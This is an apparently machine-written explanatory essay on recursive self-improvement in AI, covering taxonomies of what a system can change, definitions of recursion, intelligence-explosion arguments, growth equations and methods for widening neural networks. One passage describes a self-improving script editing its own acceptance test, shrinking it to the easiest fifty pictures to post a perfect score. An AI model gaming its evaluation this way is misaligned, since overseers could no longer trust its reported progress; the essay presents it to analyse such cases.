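# Routes to recursive self-improvement in AI: adding capacity, meta-learning and rewriting the program

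## What a self-improving system can change about itself

In artificial intelligence, self-improvement is a process in which a system changes itself, or produces a changed copy, and performs better as a result. It is recursive when the improved system makes the next improvement, so that the changes it keeps can affect how it makes later ones. The idea goes back at least to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Researchers have since built systems that carry out parts of this process. Some neural networks grow while they train, and others learn their own learning rules. More recently, agents built on large language models (models that are trained on text and can also write code) have begun to edit their own source code.

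Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, collected 1,250 papers on the subject from 2024 to 2026, and 74% of them appeared in 2026. They complain that the field's vocabulary (self-refine, self-reward, self-play, self-evolve) lumps very different things together. A model that rereads its draft and fixes an error counts as self-improving, and so does an agent that rewrites its own codebase. To tell such cases apart, we need to know which part of the system changes and which parts stay fixed.

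### The parts of a learning system

A small program can sort pictures of handwritten digits into ten classes. Each picture is a grid of 28 by 28 grey values, which gives 784 input numbers. Each of 32 artificial neurons computes a weighted sum of these numbers and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. The 32 results feed ten output neurons, one per digit, and the program picks the digit with the largest output. The weights, together with one extra constant per neuron, are the network's **parameters**. The first 32 neurons have 784 × 32 + 32 parameters and the ten output neurons have 32 × 10 + 10, for a total of 25,450.

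The **architecture** is the number of layers, the number of neurons in each layer, and the connections between them. It determines how many parameters the network has and which functions from pictures to digits it could compute with the right weights. Capacity is how much a system can represent or compute, and the number of neurons is one rough measure of it.

The **learning algorithm**, or update rule, turns data and feedback into changes in the parameters. Here it is gradient descent. The program shows the network a batch of labelled pictures, measures the error $L$, works out how $L$ would respond to a small change in each weight $w$, and moves every weight a little way downhill:

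$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. An optimiser is a particular version of this update rule. Momentum, a common alternative, carries over part of the previous steps, so the weights keep moving in a direction that has worked for a while.

The layer around the network is a script that loads the pictures, builds the network, runs the optimiser and then measures accuracy on pictures the network has not trained on. In systems built on language models, this layer is much larger, and most people call it a **scaffold** or harness. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a modern agent as a large general-purpose model coupled to a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. All of this runs on **hardware**.

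Another part, easy to overlook, is the **acceptance test**, the procedure that decides whether a proposed change is kept. For example, the script might try out a change and keep it only if accuracy rises on 5,000 pictures set aside for this test. Any claim of improvement presupposes an acceptance test because, as Chen and colleagues point out, "better" means better according to some evaluator.

Ordinary training changes only one of these parts, the parameters. Ren and colleagues therefore don't consider the perceptron of 1958 (an early neural network) or Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959 fully self-improving. Both got better with experience, but their architectures and learning algorithms stayed the same. This distinction is partly a convention, since training does improve the system, but it is a sensible place to start.

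### Three routes, and what each leaves fixed

The digit classifier can go beyond ordinary training in three ways.

A self-improving system can add capacity. When accuracy stalls, the script widens the hidden layer from 32 neurons to 64, which brings the parameter count to 50,890, and training continues. The optimiser, the rule for when to widen the layer and the test for whether to keep the wider network all stay the same.

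The system can change its learning algorithm. The network's architecture stays the same, including its 32 neurons, but an outer process trains it several times, with a different optimiser or learning rate each time, and keeps the settings that gave the best accuracy on the reserved pictures. This is a very simple case of meta-learning, in which one learning process (the outer loop) improves another (the inner loop). The outer loop's method of trying and comparing settings doesn't change.

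A self-improving system can also rewrite its program. A process with write access to the script proposes edits to any line. An edit might widen the layer or swap the optimiser, so this route includes adding capacity and meta-learning. An edit might also change how the program searches for further edits or the criteria for accepting them. Only what lies outside the editable code stays fixed: the hardware, the software that runs the script and, in many existing systems, a test that the program cannot edit.

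A digit classifier cannot rewrite its own program, because it only outputs digits. Something else, such as a random search or a language model, has to propose the edits. The "self" that improves is then the whole system of network, script and proposer, and much confusion about self-improvement comes from not specifying what the "self" includes.

### The five axes of Wang, Dorchen and Jin

*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) divides the learner more finely. It writes the learner's state at time $t$ as $s_t = \langle A_t, H_t, Z_t, F_t, M_t \rangle$, where each letter stands for an axis along which the learner can change. A self-modification uses this state and a finite amount of evidence to produce a new state.

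| Axis | What it covers | Example in the digit classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic ($A$) | Update rules, schedules, stopping rules | Momentum replaces plain gradient descent |
| Representational ($H$) | The set of functions the learner can choose from | Functions that 64 neurons can compute and 32 cannot |
| Architectural ($Z$) | Wiring, depth, width, routing | The hidden layer goes from 32 neurons to 64 |
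| Substrate ($F$) | The kind of machine and its memory | The script moves to a machine with more memory |
| Metacognitive ($M$) | The filter that selects, orders and approves changes | The required gain in accuracy goes up or down |

The parameters are not a separate axis, because choosing weights means choosing one function from $H$. A faster chip of the same kind makes no difference to the analysis, which counts the examples a learner needs and ignores running time.

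Adding capacity changes a system along the architectural axis, but it matters because of its effect on representation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they could treat architecture as part of representation, but they keep it separate because it is what engineers actually change. Changing the optimiser falls on the algorithmic axis. Rewriting the program can change the system along any axis, and it is the only one of the three routes, as defined here, that reaches the metacognitive axis.

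Their worked example shows why the algorithmic and representational axes differ in kind. A learner must divide the points between −1 and 1 into two classes, and it does so by the sign of a polynomial of degree $d$. It may switch from gradient descent to a more sophisticated method, which changes how it searches among the polynomials of degree $d$. It may also raise $d$ by one. Every polynomial it could use before is still available, with a leading coefficient of zero, so $H_t \subseteq H_{t+1}$. If the true classes switch sides three times along the line, the learner needs at least a cubic, and no optimiser will find one among the quadratics. Raising the degree, for its part, gives the learner more to choose from and no new way of choosing. (The paper's main theorem concerns how far such a set can grow before guarantees of learning fail.)

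Programmers routinely use software to tune a network's settings, and the same tool can follow either route depending on which setting it adjusts. Under this scheme, a tuner that adjusts the learning rate works on the algorithmic axis, while one that adjusts depth, width or the strength of regularisation (a penalty that discourages complicated functions) changes what the learner can represent.

### When self-improvement is recursive

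Several surveys from 2026 use nearly the same test for recursion. For Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, the question is "whether a retained modification changes how the next improvement is produced". Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, put the process into an equation:

$$X^{(k+1)} = \mathcal{I}^{(k)}\left(X^{(k)}; \Phi^{(k)}\right)$$

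$X$ is whatever changes in round $k$, $\Phi$ is the feedback, and $\mathcal{I}$ is the "improver", the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. In plain self-improvement, $X$ gets better while $\mathcal{I}$ stays the same in every round. Self-improvement becomes recursive when the improver also changes and the revised improver runs the next round. *Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction for systems that work with images. An agent with a fixed updater "self-evolves", and only an agent that revises its updater improves recursively.

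The growing classifier fails this test. With 64 neurons it labels digits better, but labelling digits is not part of widening or training networks. The next widening will use the same growth rule, optimiser and acceptance test. This could change if the network also proposed the changes, as when a language model writes code for its own training. The new neurons would then help produce the next improvement, which might be different even though the learning algorithm was the same.

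The classifier that changes its optimiser is harder to place, because the surveys disagree about such cases. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) counts a change to the update rule as a change to the improvement mechanism, provided the system keeps it for later rounds. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a similar system, which revises the code defining a robot's reward and then uses it to train the robot's next policy. On this reading the classifier passes, since all its later training uses the new optimiser. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) is stricter. It separates the learned policy $h$, the inductive bias $B$ that shapes how policies are learned, and the function $\mathcal{U}$ that revises the bias, and reserves "recursive" for retained changes to $\mathcal{U}$. The classifier fails this test because the new optimiser belongs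 with $B$, and the procedure that found it (try several, keep the best) has not changed.

The two readings differ over whether "the next improvement" means the next set of weights or the next optimiser. The new optimiser helps to produce the next weights but plays no part in producing the next optimiser, so the claim that a meta-learning system is recursive is ambiguous unless the speaker specifies which is meant.

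Whether the classifier that edits its script also changes how it improves depends on which line it edits. An edit that sharpens each picture before the network labels it makes the classifier better but doesn't change the search for edits. An edit to the code that proposes edits, such as one that makes it consult a log of past failures, passes even the strict version of the test, because the revised code proposes the next edit. But not every change inside the improver passes. *Who Improves the Robot?* warns that components used only for improvement can change as part of running the existing mechanism, as when the system adds another failure to its log.

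Edits to the acceptance test are a special case because they can raise a system's score without improving the system. Chen and colleagues call self-improvement "bounded" when it works against a fixed, external evaluator and "open-ended" when the system also modifies the criteria or machinery of improvement. They place nearly all of the 1,250 papers they examined in the bounded group. In the digit classifier example, a script with access to its own test could cut the 5,000 reserved pictures down to the fifty easiest and record a perfect score. That edit is recursive in form because it changes how the program selects every later improvement, but the classifier would be no better at reading digits.

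So a system can pass the test for recursion and gain nothing from it. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) reports two terms from a survey by Duan and colleagues: recursion is structural when an inherited revision controls a later round of improvement, and effective when the revision yields better successors under comparable budgets and independent assessment. But Liu and colleagues stress that an improver that never gets stronger can still produce a lineage of ever stronger agents. For the classifier, a fair check would start the old and new proposers from the same script, give each the same amount of computing, and score the results on pictures that neither could use.

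### Why people talk past each other

"Recursive self-improvement" has two common senses, so agreeing on the test would not end the confusion. The online discussion *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* calls them "easy" and "hard". In the easy sense, AI systems replace human researchers and build other, better AI systems. The discussion's example is GPT-5 training GPT-6 from scratch. In the hard sense, a system alters itself in ways that go beyond adjusting its weights, while keeping exactly the same memories and goals. An example would be GPT-5 turning itself into something else without losing any of the information in its weights.

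AI companies mostly use the term in the successor sense. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defined recursive self-improvement as an AI system fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor. The company wrote that this had not happened yet, although by May its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the term for AI that aids its own research and development, and explains in a footnote that the "self" is purely structural. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) allows the improving system to be a distributed research setup of AI agents, humans, automated evaluators and computers, with no single AI rewriting itself. Cunningham's *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) records Jack Clark of Anthropic distinguishing a "maximalist" version, the autonomous successor, from a weaker "prosaic"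 one, in which the AI labs' own productivity speeds up.

The hard sense is closer to the older idea of a "seed AI". In a mailing-list message, *Re: AI*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that he had invented the term. He defined a seed AI as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture. He expected it to redesign itself to be more intelligent, then use its new intelligence to do so again, until it reached the limits of its hardware or was clever enough to create nanotechnology.

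If told that recursive self-improvement has begun, someone thinking of the seed AI will look for a program that understands and rewrites itself, while someone thinking of the labs will point to the share of code that AI writes. They can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether it has begun. One reply in the discussion calls the matter a continuum and asks how far out of the loop humans must be before the process fully counts. That seems the better question for the successor sense. The opening post claims that self-improvement in the hard sense carries no danger of misalignment (an AI ending up with goals its makers did not intend) because the system creates no successor, but it simply stipulates that the goals survive the change. One would need to find out whether a real edit preserves them, and an edit that did would also preserve any goals that were wrong to begin with.

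Continuity and recursion are also separate, as the digit classifier shows. If the script discards the old network and trains one with 64 neurons from random weights, it has built a successor. If it instead adds 32 neurons to the existing network and sets their outgoing weights to zero, the network's answers stay the same and training continues from there. The second procedure has the continuity that the hard sense requires but still fails the test for recursion. A lab whose models design their successors might pass that test even if nothing carries over from one model to the next.

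### The question about capacity

Suppose a system can only add capacity, while its learning method, growth rule and acceptance test stay as its makers wrote them. Its abilities might compound, with each gain speeding up later gains enough to keep the proportional growth rate from falling. Or they might only accumulate, continuing to grow but at a declining proportional rate.

Opinions on this predate most of the evidence. Roman Yampolskiy's 2015 classification, as *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises it, counts improvement within a fixed algorithmic framework, such as automated search for network architectures, as "weak" recursive self-improvement and holds that it inevitably meets diminishing returns. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: Seed AI milestones*, also separated weak from strong self-improvement, but his weak cases do not obviously meet diminishing returns. He wrote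 that human culture made further knowledge easier to develop without altering the hardware of human intelligence, and he described its growth as roughly exponential. By that description, culture compounded while the underlying learner stayed the same. Widening a network differs from culture in that it adds room for knowledge rather than knowledge itself. The central question is whether an unchanging learning algorithm can ever use that room to produce the compounding growth Yudkowsky attributed to culture.

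## When self-improvement compounds

Whether added capacity can compound depends on what makes any self-improvement compound. I. J. Good thought the answer was obvious, but he left out a step that much of the later work on the subject tries to supply.

### From better machines to an explosion

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. As premises and conclusion, his argument of 1965 runs:

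1. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can.
4. Therefore there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

Line 3 follows from the premises, but line 4 needs further support. Chalmers (2010) provides part of it in *The Singularity*. If humans designed the ultraintelligent machine, then that machine, being a better designer than any human, can design something better than itself. The same reasoning applies to whatever it builds, which gives an endless series of better machines. The argument doesn't establish how much better each machine is or how long each one takes to build, and an explosion depends on both.

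Chalmers's own version uses three levels. AI is a system at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

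Each line includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps a system from using its ability to create intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest.

Good's reasoning supports premise 3. If the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than its creator, and each system can create another that is 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence would increase a hundredfold in 49 generations. Chalmers calls the assumption behind this the **proportionality thesis**, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He also shows how it could fail. If a gain of 10% led to a gain of 5%, then 2.5% and so on, each machine would be better than the last, but none would ever be more than about 21% above the starting point.

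Chalmers finds the thesis plausible because small differences between human designers seem to make large differences to what they design. For example, Alan Turing gave us the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. But this example compares two designers at one moment, and the thesis has to hold over a long series of designs in which the easy improvements are made first. Thorstad makes this objection in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but argues that no one has given enough evidence for rapid growth sustained over many orders of magnitude.

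Shrinking gains do not determine whether self-improvement has a limit. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, points out that the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … passes every finite number even though its terms shrink towards zero. This is correct, but the sum needs 12,367 terms to pass ten, so a system that improved on this schedule would progress disappointingly slowly even though it had no upper limit.

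### Being good at a task and improving the learner

Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, thinks the argument confuses the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve that intelligence. Chalmers writes that if machine learning produces an AI, we will probably soon be able to improve the learning algorithm, but Walsh sees no reason to expect this. A system can use a learning algorithm to get better at understanding text without being able to improve the algorithm. Deep learning had recently made great advances in recognising speech and objects, largely through more data and bigger networks, but none of those advances had improved deep learning itself, which people had to do. Walsh adds that humans also find it much easier to get better at a particular task than at learning in general.

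The growing digit classifier is a clear example of what Walsh has in mind, because its skill at reading digits does not help it grow.

Chalmers answers this objection in a part of his paper that Walsh does not discuss. There he drops the word "intelligence" and requires only a self-amplifying capacity $G$, meaning that increases in $G$ go along with proportionate or greater increases in the ability to create systems with more of $G$. His example is programming ability. If raising $G$ enough can always raise some other ability we care about, $H$, then $H$ explodes along with $G$. The argument survives even if Walsh is right about every speech recogniser ever built, because it needs only one kind of system whose skill is also the skill of making such systems.

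Yampolskiy answers more bluntly that a system superior to humans in all domains is also superior in AI research. That is true by definition, but it doesn't establish how much room for improvement there is. Yampolskiy admits this, and calls Walsh's objection probably the strongest of those he considers.

Part of this objection is now out of date. Walsh was writing about systems that labelled sounds and pictures, whereas language models now write most of the code at the company that trains Claude, so a candidate for $G$ exists. His distinction still matters, because a system that keeps getting better is not necessarily getting better at improving. Where a system does help to improve its successor, the proportionality thesis becomes a question about the size of what Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls the returns on cognitive reinvestment. If these returns are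 low enough, the process dies out. If they are moderate, it resembles the steady growth of the world economy, and if they are high, it becomes an intelligence explosion.

### The growth equation

The usual way to make this precise is a differential equation:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

Here $A$ is capability, $k$ sets the overall pace, and the growth exponent $r$ describes how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the proportional growth rate, $kA^{r-1}$. As $A$ rises, this rate falls if $r$ is below 1, stays constant if $r$ is 1, and rises if $r$ is above 1. So self-improvement compounds when $r$ is at least 1, and gains merely accumulate when $r$ is lower.

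With $A = 1$ at the start and $k = 1$, three values of $r$ are easy to solve by hand.

For $r = 0.5$, the equation is $dA/\sqrt{A} = dt$. Integrating from $A = 1$ at $t = 0$ gives $2\sqrt{A} - 2 = t$, so $A = (1 + t/2)^2$. Capability grows without limit, but only quadratically.

For $r = 1$, the solution is $A = e^t$, ordinary exponential growth.

For $r = 2$, the equation is $dA/A^2 = dt$. Integrating gives $1 - 1/A = t$, so $A = 1/(1-t)$. This growth is called singular because $A$ passes every finite level before $t = 1$.

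| $r$ | $A$ at $t=0.5$ | at $t=0.9$ | at $t=0.99$ | at $t=2$ | Time taken by successive doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.24 | 4 | 0.83, 1.17, 1.66, … |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.69 | 7.39 | 0.69, 0.69, 0.69, … |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 100 | No value | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, … |

The last column shows the difference best. Each doubling takes $2^{1-r}$ times as long as the one before it. For $r = 2$, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many fit into one unit of time.

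Any exponent above 1 eventually has this effect. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) gives an upper bound on the date, which is $1/(r-1)$ for the starting values used here. An exponent of 1.1 postpones the singularity to $t = 10$, and one of 1.01 to $t = 100$. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) likewise concludes from a range of models that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth.

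Compounding growth can still be slow. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing exponentially at 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. And almost everyone who uses these equations expects them to fit for a while and then fail before any real quantity becomes infinite. Thorstad's example is a well-known model from 1960, which fitted hyperbolic growth (the kind that $r = 2$ produces) to the world's population and predicted that it would be infinite by 2026. The fit was reasonable for much of the twentieth century, but then growth slowed, and the United Nations projection he cites has the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

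### Where the exponent comes from

So far $r$ is just a number. Recent work derives it from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the derivation. Jones's equation for the growth of technology is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

where $L$ is the number of researchers and $\delta$ is the productivity of each.

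The exponent $\lambda$ accounts for duplicated effort. If $\lambda$ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. In practice they repeat each other's work and spend time coordinating, so Jones takes $\lambda$ to be at most 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.41 times as fast.

The exponent $\beta$ accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Thorstad gives the example of medicine, where a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on $A$ is $1 - \beta$, which is below 1 for any positive $\beta$, so progress accumulates but never compounds. According to Jones, exponential progress came from an exponentially growing population.

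AI changes the equation because the researchers can be programs. Let $A$ now stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research labour it delivers per unit of computing, and let $C$ be the amount of computing available. If AI does all the research, the labour is the product of the two, $L = CA$. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta (CA)^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

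With $C$ held constant, this is the growth equation again, with $k = \delta C^\lambda$ and

$$r = 1 + \lambda - \beta$$

Doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the artificial workforce, which multiplies the pace of research by $2^\lambda$. It also uses up the easier ideas, which divides the proportional pace by $2^\beta$. Growth compounds if $\lambda$ is at least as large as $\beta$, and it is singular if $\lambda$ is larger. With $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.4$ the exponent is 1.2, while swapping the two values gives 0.8 and a growth rate that falls over time. The outcome therefore depends heavily on $\lambda$ and $\beta$, whose measured values are uncertain.

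The amount of computing, $C$, appears in $k$ but not in $r$. Doubling the number of computers once makes everything go $2^\lambda$ times faster from then on, but growth that was accumulating keeps accumulating. More hardware changes the exponent only if the research also brings in more hardware, so that $C$ grows with $A$.

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) gives one reason to doubt Jones's ceiling on $\lambda$. It argues that multiplying the capacity of a single machine by $n$ multiplies its scientific output by much more than $n$, because human scientists share ideas through speech, a very narrow channel, while every part of a large machine can have rapid access to every other part. If Solomonoff was right, $\lambda$ could exceed 1 for a single growing system even though it stays below 1 for a growing group of researchers. But he offered this as an afterthought,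 with no measurements, and large computers have communication problems too.

### Why the length of the loop matters

In the growth equation, capability feeds back into itself continuously, but real improvement comes in steps. A new model can't help with research until it has been designed and trained, and a new chip must first be manufactured. Ord argues that this changes the conclusion about singularities.

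Take the equation for $r = 2$ and replace continuous growth with a rule for each turn of the loop: add $A^2$ to $A$. Starting from 1, the sequence is

$$1, \; 2, \; 6, \; 42, \; 1806, \; 3{,}263{,}442, \; \ldots$$

The growth factor increases with each step (2, 3, 7, 43, 1807), so growth is much faster than exponential. But if every turn takes one unit of time, there is no singularity, because by any given date the system has completed a finite number of turns and each has added a finite amount. At $t = 1$, when the continuous version reaches infinity, the stepwise version has only reached 2. Replacing $A^2$ with a faster-growing function still doesn't produce a singularity.

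A singularity therefore requires the turns to get shorter. Let $T_n$ be the generation time of the $n$th turn and $\Delta A_n$ the gain it brings. Ord's theorem is that $A$ has a singularity if and only if

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n < \infty \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n = \infty$$

For $A$ to pass every level before a fixed date, the generation times must have a finite sum and the gains must have an infinite one. If the times sum to infinity, only finitely many turns fit before any date. If the gains have a finite sum, $A$ stays under a ceiling however many turns there are. If both requirements are met, infinitely many turns finish before a fixed date, and their gains carry $A$ past every level.

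The best-known illustration is a series of doublings in computer speed that Ord credits to Solomonoff. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research. Once the researchers are programs running on those computers, every doubling makes them twice as fast, so the first doubling takes two years, the next one year, and the one after that half a year:

$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \cdots = 4$$

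The times sum to four years and the gains have no limit, so both conditions hold.

These round figures match a passage by Yudkowsky from 1996 that Chalmers quotes. Solomonoff's own model was a pair of equations,

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx, \qquad \frac{d \ln x}{dt} = ac$$

in which $c$ is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, $x$ is the computing power a dollar buys, and $R$ is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Both $c$ and $x$ start at 1, and Solomonoff chose $a$ so that a community of constant size would double $x$ every four years. Combining the equations gives $dc/dt = a(c^2 - 1)/2 + R$, which behaves like the growth equation with $r = 2$ once $c$ is large. If each year's spending at first buys the equivalent of a tenth of the human community, $c$ becomes infinite after about 11 years. Cutting the spending to a tenth of that only delays the date to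 between 21 and 22 years.

In this model, capacity compounds as hardware gets cheaper and machines more numerous, but no machine learns better than the ones before it. The compounding depends on the added machines doing the research that makes further capacity cheaper, and on that research never getting harder (in Jones's terms, $\beta$ is zero). Solomonoff singled out the continued exponential fall in computing costs as the critical part. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, and expected growth of at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

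His equations are also continuous, so they leave out the time it takes to build anything. Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. He estimates that designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines takes decades, improving how a model trains takes months, and revising a scaffold takes seconds. The very short loops improve only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if everything else stays the same.

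### Faster than exponential, without a singularity

If each generation takes some minimum time, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it cannot reach a singularity. For example, if a measure of capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on, it would reach about 310 times its starting value after a year. The growth rate would keep climbing, but the measure would be finite on every future date.

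Continuous equations can also produce such growth, though only in a narrow range. Ord's example is $dA/dt = A \log A$. The time needed to climb from $A_0$ to infinity under any rule $dA/dt = f(A)$ is

$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

and for $A \log A$ this integral is infinite. The solution is $A = A_0^{e^t}$, an exponential of an exponential. Starting from $A_0 = e$, it passes 15 at $t = 1$, 1,600 at $t = 2$ and 500 million at $t = 3$. The rule could arise if $A$ counts AI researchers and each one's productivity rises with the logarithm of their number, because they learn a little from each other. Ray Kurzweil, who did much to popularise the word "singularity", preferred this form because it avoids infinity, as Ord found after working it out himself.

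Whether a process has a singularity is a poor guide to how alarming it would be. Ord illustrates this with two extreme cases. In the first, the $n$th turn takes $1/n$ units of time and multiplies $A$ by $2^A$. The times sum to infinity, so there is no singularity, but $A$ grows from 1 to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits, all before $t = 2.1$. In the second, the $n$th turn takes $1/n^{1.01}$ units of time and adds $1/n$ to $A$. This process has a singularity at about $t = 100.6$, but one unit of time before it, after some $10^{200}$ turns, $A$ has grown by only about 461.

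So the length of the loop matters long before anything approaches infinity. Yudkowsky gives an example from nuclear physics, which also uses the term "generation time". In the first human-made self-sustaining chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. The doubling was that slow because a small fraction of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. Without that delay, the same multiplication factor would have doubled the reaction every tenth of a second.

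The arithmetic for AI research is similar. If each turn of the loop improves capability by 10%, two turns a year give 21% annual growth, while weekly turns multiply capability by about 142 in a year. Ord suggests that if each turn keeps improving capability by the same proportion, growth might start as an exponential at human speed, become faster than exponential while AI shortens the loop, and then settle into a much steeper exponential once the loop can't get any shorter. Eventually capability would level off near some limit. In the middle phase, a hyperbola might fit the data well, and nobody could tell from the data alone that the singularity it predicted would never arrive.

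### The problem of scale

Everything above treats capability as a number, but whether improvement compounds depends on how that number is defined. In chess, a player's Elo rating is the logarithm of a strength score, and the ratio of two players' scores gives the odds that one beats the other. A difference of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If a chess program gains 100 points every year, its rating grows linearly, but its odds against an opponent of fixed strength grow exponentially, by a factor of about 1.8 every year. The same program therefore has an $r$ of 0 when capability is measured by Elo rating and an $r$ of 1 when it is measured by odds.

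Walsh makes this point about intelligence in general, and Chalmers concedes that if his argument succeeds on one measure, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled version of it, perhaps a logarithmic one. Chalmers proposes using only measures that fit our intuitions about intelligence. That is little help here, because we have no clear intuition about whether to use ratings or odds. The proportionality thesis and the claim that a system's abilities compound have no definite meaning until someone chooses a scale.

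Singularities depend less on the choice of scale. If a quantity passes every finite level before some date, its logarithm does too, so Ord argues that disputes over logarithms don't affect whether growth is singular. The exception is a scale with a ceiling, such as reliability. A system that fails once in 100 tasks is 99% reliable, and one that fails once in 1,000 is 99.9% reliable. If the average number of tasks between failures goes to infinity, reliability only reaches 100%. Ord warns that the "time horizon" used by the evaluation group METR is somewhat like this. This widely used measure is based on how long people would take to do the tasks that AI systems can complete. It could become infinite when a system does one kind of task perfectly but still lacks other abilities.

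Jafari and colleagues try to settle the matter with a standard scale. They measure the ratio by which a system's error on each of a set of benchmark tasks exceeds the lowest achievable error, and define one unit of capability as a reduction of that ratio by a factor of $e$. This makes results comparable, but the logarithm in their definition is again a choice. A system that halves the ratio every year improves linearly on their scale and exponentially on a scale that uses the inverse of the ratio.

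Efficiency is a better candidate because it has a unit. If a program does the same research with half the computing, its efficiency has doubled, and the step $L = CA$ relies on that meaning. But as Ord notes, the equation then describes an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence, and unlimited labour of today's kind might still fail at work whose quality is hard to check. Capacity also has natural units, such as neurons or parameters, but doubling a network's neurons may not make it any better at producing the next doubling.

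## How networks add capacity without changing how they learn

How a network adds capacity partly determines whether that capacity can compound. *Self-Expanding Neural Networks* (Mitchell, Menzenbach and colleagues, 2023) divides the problem into three decisions: when to add neurons, where to put them, and what starting weights to give them. Researchers have worked on these decisions since the late 1980s, and engineers now use some of the results to train large language models more cheaply.

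The starting weights are the most delicate of the three, because a careless choice can wipe out what the network has already learned.

### Splitting a neuron

Take a hidden neuron with an outgoing weight of 0.8. Its nonlinear function is ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves other sums alone. If the neuron's activation for some picture is 1.5, it adds 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 to a sum in the next layer. Now replace it with two copies. Both keep the original's incoming weights, so both have an activation of 1.5, and each gets half of the outgoing weight:

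$$0.4 \times 1.5 + 0.4 \times 1.5 = 1.2$$

The same is true for every other picture, so the wider network computes the same function as the old one. *Net2Net* (2015) introduced this kind of function-preserving growth. In general, it divides each copied unit's outgoing weights by the number of copies.

But two exact copies are no more useful than one neuron. Let $\delta$ be the derivative of the error with respect to the next layer's sum, and let $x$ be one of the neuron's inputs. While the neuron is active, the derivative of the error with respect to the incoming weight on $x$ is $\delta \times 0.4 \times x$ for both copies. Because the copies start out identical and receive identical updates, they stay identical throughout training. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) call this a "symmetry lock" in *SPARKLING* and show that it persists under both AdamW and Muon, two widely used optimisers.

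A small difference between the two copies is enough to break the symmetry. If their outgoing weights are 0.5 and 0.3, their contributions still add up to 1.2, but the derivatives for the first copy's incoming weights are 5/3 as large as those for the second's. The incoming weights therefore become different, and the copies can learn to respond to different things. Another method is to add a little random noise to the copied weights, which changes the output slightly. Yu and colleagues leave the copied weights exact and break the symmetry in the optimiser, by keeping the record of past gradients for the original neurons and erasing it for the new ones.

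A new neuron doesn't have to be a copy at all. It can have any incoming weights if its outgoing weights start at zero, like those of the 32 extra neurons in the digit classifier. The zero weights still receive a gradient, so the neuron joins in after the first update. (If the incoming weights were zero as well, a ReLU neuron with no constant term would never receive a gradient and would stay dead.)

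### Adding a layer

The matching way to add depth is to insert a layer that passes its input through unchanged. Each neuron in the new layer has a weight of 1 from the neuron in the same position in the layer below, weights of 0 from all the others, and no constant term. Activations of 2, 0 and 1.5 therefore come out as 2, 0 and 1.5.

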